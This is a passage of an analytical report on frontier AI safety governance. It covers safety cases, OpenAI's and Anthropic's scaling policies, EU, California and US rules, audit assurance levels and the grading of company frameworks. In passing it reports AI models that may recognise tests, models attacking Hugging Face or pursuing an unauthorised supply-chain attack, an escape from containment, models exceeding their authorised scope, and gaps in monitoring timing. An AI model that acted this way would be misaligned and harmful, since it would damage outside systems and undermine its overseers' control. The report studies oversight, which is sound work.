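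The low result depends mostly on the 2% estimate, which is based partly on tests that a model might recognise as tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If that raised the estimate from 2% to 10%, the result would rise to 4%. The main advantage of a safety case over a bare conclusion is that readers can dispute a particular step.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. The August report includes a review by Claude, which may find gaps with little effort but is not an independent check on a model suspected of hiding things. A designer should assign someone to argue against the case, with equal access to the evidence and no stake in the release date.

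OpenAI is moving in the same direction, but more tentatively. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. The guidelines cover training but not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

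### OpenAI acts on doubt

Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model rated "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and for a model rated "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence.

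OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much this can disrupt development. On 7 August 2026, the company paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls, because the model might be Critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It delayed its largest planned training run while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

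Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The alert may take up to 30 minutes to arrive, so an agent could act for an hour before it is paused. A pause within an hour would have been soon enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach, but an agent can publish a malicious software package in much less time.

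OpenAI had been less cautious about which models to monitor. According to Constantin, its chief scientist told reporters that the model that attacked Hugging Face ran without this monitoring because the company had underestimated it. A company that monitors only the models it already considers dangerous will miss any it has underestimated, even if it rates models cautiously.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a three-stage procedure. Models start in isolated research environments, then employees use them for practical work, and finally they reach outside users. Each move requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. In the research stage, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Alignment and controls on the wider system matter more as the model gains more access.

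The stages are a clear improvement on a single check before release, but the account is vague about who decides. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, whereas a stricter procedure would require that review. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that none of the outside assessments OpenAI arranged that month checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

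OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). If so, OpenAI stopped the release because of a propensity result, whereas the High and Critical levels describe capability. A framework should also state how often a model may exceed its instructions before the company must hold it back, so that the next decision doesn't depend on how worried executives are at the time.

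OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* that autumn, and in late September it was still working on another framework to codify its existing safety-case practices.

### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Until 2026, Anthropic's written policy was stricter. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

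Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Version 3.4, of 8 July, keeps this reasoning.

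The argument has some force, but Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. Anthropic could have kept pausing as the default and allowed itself to resume after publishing evidence that a less careful competitor was catching up. Instead, the policy commits Anthropic to delay only if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Clear evidence about competitors' secret projects is rare, so this commitment will seldom apply. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, which arguably satisfied the condition about its own model. Whether it must delay would then depend only on the evidence about competitors.

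*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin's objection that Anthropic has abandoned any commitment of its own to slow down when it can't give assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by pointing to costly decisions such as strict biological filters and the delay of Mythos. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but a commitment is meant to hold even if those intentions change.

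Risk reports have taken over much of the pause's former role. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report covering both its models and its protections. Anthropic must estimate the remaining risk from each threat, explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose where its practice departed from the previous report. In February, Anthropic concluded that its continued work passed a "societal cost-benefit test". By August it had raised its rating of the sabotage risk from "very low" to "low", citing its models' break-ins, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

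Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a worse rating, but its policy sets no rating at which it must stop. A company's rating could go from "very low" to "low" to "moderate" over a year, and the company could conclude each time that the benefits were worth the risk. The designer of a similar report should specify what action each rating requires before anyone assigns a rating.

Anthropic remains free to pause, and version 3.1 states this explicitly. In late November it announced a six-week slowdown in developing new models. In January it will review its progress and extend the slowdown if it isn't satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. The announcement says when the review will happen, but only Anthropic can judge whether it is satisfied.

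### Testing before staff use the model

A release decision comes too late to prevent harms that can happen inside the company. An agent can sabotage safety research or break into an outside system during training, and it can speed up AI research without becoming a product. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, so a model at the High level could do a lot of internal work before then.

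When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. By then, employees may have used the model for weeks. Anthropic's August report describes a separate review before internal deployment. That review is the more useful safeguard because it happens early enough to prevent harm.

Long training runs need tests along the way because a model's abilities can change after it passes the first test. Suppose a run lasts 12 weeks, and the length of hacking challenge the model can solve doubles every four weeks. A model that starts at two hours reaches the eight-hour limit in week 8 and ends at 16 hours. A company that tests only at the end learns this four weeks late. If it tests every two weeks and has protections ready to switch on when the model reaches about 5.7 hours, they will be in place before the model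 passes eight hours.

The company also needs a way to stop the run quickly. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape, and has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

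Smaller trial runs can reveal problems before a company commits to a long training run, though Anthropic warns in its August report that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A company therefore has to test its containment before it knows how capable its next model will be. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest existing models try to break out of the containment. If they succeed, the containment isn't ready for a stronger model.

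## Standards, reporting and outside checks

The company that develops a model usually writes the safety framework, pays for the tests, sets the limit the model has to meet and employs the executives who approve its release. Governments can replace some of these private rules with shared ones, and outside auditors can check whether companies follow the rules. By December 2026 the European Union and California had put parts of this into law, while the main federal arrangement in the United States was voluntary.

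| Instrument | Force | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code | The Act is law; signing the Code is one way to show compliance | The developer, within the Code's rules | External evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Law | The developer | The developer describes how it uses third parties |
| US accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | The developer | An external auditor, due by 31 December 2026 |

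California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only inside the company. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own commitments gives them a reason to write vague ones, since a promise to "consider" a pause is much harder to break than a promise to pause. Careful testing can also cost more than the fine. The largest laboratory trial of biological uplift cost nearly twice the maximum for one violation. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

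Companies can also face lawsuits over their testing. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November 2026, and the company called the suit unfair, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had written to the state's governor to support annual independent audits.

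### What the EU Code asks for

The Code sets out how developers should define limits on risk but leaves the choice of limits to them. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin and hold the model back if the risk is too high. Because one tier must be unreached, the developer has to define the next threshold before a model reaches it. But two signatories could still accept very different amounts of risk and both comply.

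Signatories also have to follow a structured process for listing risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared this requirement with the practice of eight developers. It cited a published framework for five and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Appendix 3 of the Code requires tests to be valid and reproducible, with elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could manage and enough time for the evaluators. It gives at least 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests. That would cover many repeated attacks on a simulated network, but the largest laboratory trial ran from June to August before anyone analysed the results. A developer that needs such a trial has to start it long before the model is finished, or run it on an earlier model.

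METR (2025) drew a later version of its example framework mainly from the Code. METR warns that this version may not fully comply with the Code, so a company that copies it still has to check that it complies.

The Code requires independent external evaluators as well as the developer's own. A developer can go without them if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. If the search fails, the developer must treat the missing check as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for failed searches is reasonable while few organisations can do the work, but a developer could make a search fail by offering too little time, access or money. Publishing the terms it offered would let others judge whether the search was serious.

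### An auditor before a standard

President Trump and six technology companies signed the American accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The signatories met officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

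The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards are in place. Until then, they can check whether a company's statements are true, such as whether monitoring runs on every internal model, but they can't judge whether its controls meet the required minimum. It would be better for the standards to come first, because a company that already knows its auditor's findings can write a standard it already meets.

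Critics of the accord object to leaving either job to the companies. A coalition letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), asks for government-set standards and mandatory, independent audits. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that supports compulsory audits, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee. This makes audits more necessary but harder to do well.

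Three bills before Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Binding safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
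| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence for each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The revised FRONTIER Act would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That would give outsiders a legal way to obtain records about automated research that only developers now hold.

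The SAFE draft is the strictest, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the hacking challenges that models can solve doubled every four months, as in the invented example of the eight-hour threshold, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. A standard written into the bill today would probably be obsolete before anyone had to meet it. It is better for such a law to name the body that sets the standard and set how often that body must revise it.

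### How much to fix early

Shared standards let readers compare companies. If one developer measures hacking ability at 50% reliability and another at 80%, their figures can differ fourfold for the same model. Regulators also need written requirements to enforce. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier survey of AI auditing that found the available standards "at best, minimal", and a later study that reported practice converging on the EU AI Act and NIST's risk management framework.

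Standardizing a test too early has its own drawbacks. If a law had required the knowledge questions once used to rule out biological risk, every company would now have to run a test that provides very little information. Companies would also train their models for the required test, and evaluators with a better one would have to run both.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American proposal from November, argues for moving quickly. It calls on NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to publish a common hazard scale within six months. The scale would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set out the safeguards for each level. Federal examiners placed inside AI companies would check those safeguards while models are being built, and defence contractors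 that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties.

This scale is modeled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a building holds, which an inspector can measure, and what would happen if it escaped. An AI model has no equivalent quantity, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks. Its danger depends on its tools, computing time and safeguards, and on who can use it, so the agencies would first have to agree how to measure capability, the hardest step in company frameworks. The proposed scale also has no level for manipulation or automated AI research.

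The proposal's best feature is its plan to test the levels against real incidents. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face ran without OpenAI's newer monitoring because the company had underestimated the model. If the scale would have put that model at a level requiring monitoring, based only on what testers knew beforehand, that is some reason to trust it. If not, the agencies should revise the scale before giving it legal force.

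Agencies can standardize some parts of an evaluation and leave the rest to evaluators. European water law sets the limit for lead and the required precision, but lets laboratories choose the test method. An AI standard could specify the definitions, the reliability level, how to count cheating and refusals, and what a report contains, while leaving evaluators free to change the tasks and elicitation methods. NIST's draft guidance and the international network's guide already take this approach to automated tests, and AISI published its own view in October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*.

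Waiting for better science won't settle how much risk the public should bear. A regulator could set a provisional acceptance standard now and revise it openly, as Europe is doing with lead.

### What a report has to contain

A reader can judge a test only if the report describes the test along with the score. Some details are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so a framework should specify in advance which ones the company may withhold, and from whom.

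| Reader's question | What to publish | What the company may withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|
| What did evaluators test? | Model version, tools, and whether safeguards were on | Details of unreleased products |
| How hard did they try? | Attempts, computing budget, days of work, methods they rejected | Prompts that defeat safeguards |
| How certain is the result? | Number of runs, interval, scoring rule, discarded runs | Secret tasks and answer keys |
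| What would have triggered action? | The threshold, the decision rule and the date of each | Nothing |
| Who did the work? | Organisation, payment, access, and who could edit the report | Names of staff who might become targets |

The fourth row allows no exceptions because the threshold and the decision rule reveal nothing about how to build a weapon or break a safeguard. If a company keeps them secret, nobody can tell whether it moved the threshold after seeing the result.

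Standard forms make omissions easier to see, because a blank line for "discarded runs" is harder to overlook than a missing sentence in a 200-page report. An audit card records the context of an audit, such as who did it, what access they had and who reviewed it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a similar layer of explanation for evaluation results, based partly on a review of published recommendations. One part of that review covered only the first five pages of Google Scholar results from 2020 to 2025, sorted by date, which favours recent work. Recommendations that appear in many papers may also be untested.

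Samples of the model's work help when companies must withhold the tasks. The EU Code asks developers to give the European AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a fault, such as a formatting error, spoiled 10% of the runs, five random samples would include an affected run only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). A reviewer would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Five samples are enough to show what the task looks like, but an auditor who wants to check the test should ask for the full logs.

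### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
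- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information. They take less on the company's word and assess risk across the whole organisation.
- AAL-3 leaves still fewer assumptions unchecked.
- AAL-4 lets auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The label is useful partly because it stops a company from presenting a friendly review of its documents as proof that it has hidden nothing.

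An audit can meet some of a level's requirements but not others. During its eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR had the kind of access AAL-2 requires, but it studied only one risk, the acceleration of AI research. It seems fairest to give such a review a level for each question it covered, instead of one for the company.

The organisation-wide view matters because many failures occur outside the model. A perfect test of Anthropic's biological weapons filters would have missed the 11 months when they were off for contractors. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use, information security and safety decisions. They also want audits to cover four groups of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

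They also propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse if any of those conditions fails. For example, after its February 2026 report on sabotage, Anthropic discovered the break-in by an early version of the same model. If the report had stated a condition such as "no unreviewed transcripts of serious incidents", the discovery would have automatically triggered a new assessment. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems continuously.

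### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company that can choose among auditors will tend to prefer the lenient ones. Suppose a model is over a threshold and each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing it. A company that tries them in turn and publishes the first pass will get a pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), even if every auditor is honest.

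Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and AI companies. They also recommend other ways of paying auditors and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Requiring companies to register each audit before it starts would also help, because there would then be a record of any abandoned audit.

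Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems helped write the paper, and these organisations could gain from a larger market for audits. This conflict of interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, but people who won't be applying for accreditation should write the accreditation rules.

An internal audit team doesn't report to the people it checks, but its members work for the company, so they can look at secret material with less risk of a leak. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the trade-offs. More access improves the audit but exposes more information, outside auditors are more independent but harder to secure, and frequent audits stay relevant but slow the development and safety teams. A sensible division is for the internal team to check every release and for an outside firm to check a sample of the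 team's work that the firm chooses itself.

Auditors who run dangerous tests need checking as well. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation of one of its own incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised software supply chain attack. AISI's independence from the developer did not prevent the incident. Accreditation should therefore cover an evaluator's containment and its duty to report incidents, as well as its finances.

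### Grading a whole framework

An audit checks whether a company does what it says. Outsiders can also assess whether the written framework commits the company to enough. Stelling and colleagues did so for twelve companies, using 65 weighted criteria. They scored each company on every criterion, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement. The next table compares the median company with a hypothetical one that adopts the best commitment any company makes on each criterion.

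| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could improve most in governance by copying each other, perhaps because they can borrow governance practices from older industries. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Even the best existing commitments on analysing risks and setting limits are weak, and they score lower than the best commitments in any other area.

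Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and their plans for dealing with loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. Several had weakened commitments between versions of their frameworks without a clear justification. A change log that gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change would help readers tell whether a company had fixed a mistake or weakened a commitment.

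The overall score is much less informative than these details. The figures in the table fit an average that gives the four parts equal weight. On that basis, a company at the median in every part could raise its total from about 18% to 32%, close to Anthropic's leading 34%, by lifting its governance score to 75% without changing any limit, test or protection. A reader who wants a pass mark should set a minimum for each part.

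Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and assesses whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A well-drafted but ineffective safeguard could therefore score highly. Their criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, some of whom helped with the grading. Another team might start from different principles and rank the companies differently. Publishing a reason for every score is a good answer to both problems, because a critic can dispute one judgement and recalculate the total.

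In its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades companies on what they do as well as what they write. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in six domains in the edition they compared with their own work, which makes the index broader than theirs but less detailed about frameworks. The July 2026 edition uses an independent review panel. Because the index also covers conduct, a company that writes well but acts badly has less of an advantage, though the panel still relies on what companies disclose. A company that reports its incidents can look worse than one that never searched for any, so a fair index should give credit for searching and reporting separately from the number of incidents found.

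Such grades also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. The December edition used evidence only up to 8 November 2025, so it did not cover Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Buyers and regulators who use an index should check which framework version and models it covers, and what has changed since the cut-off.
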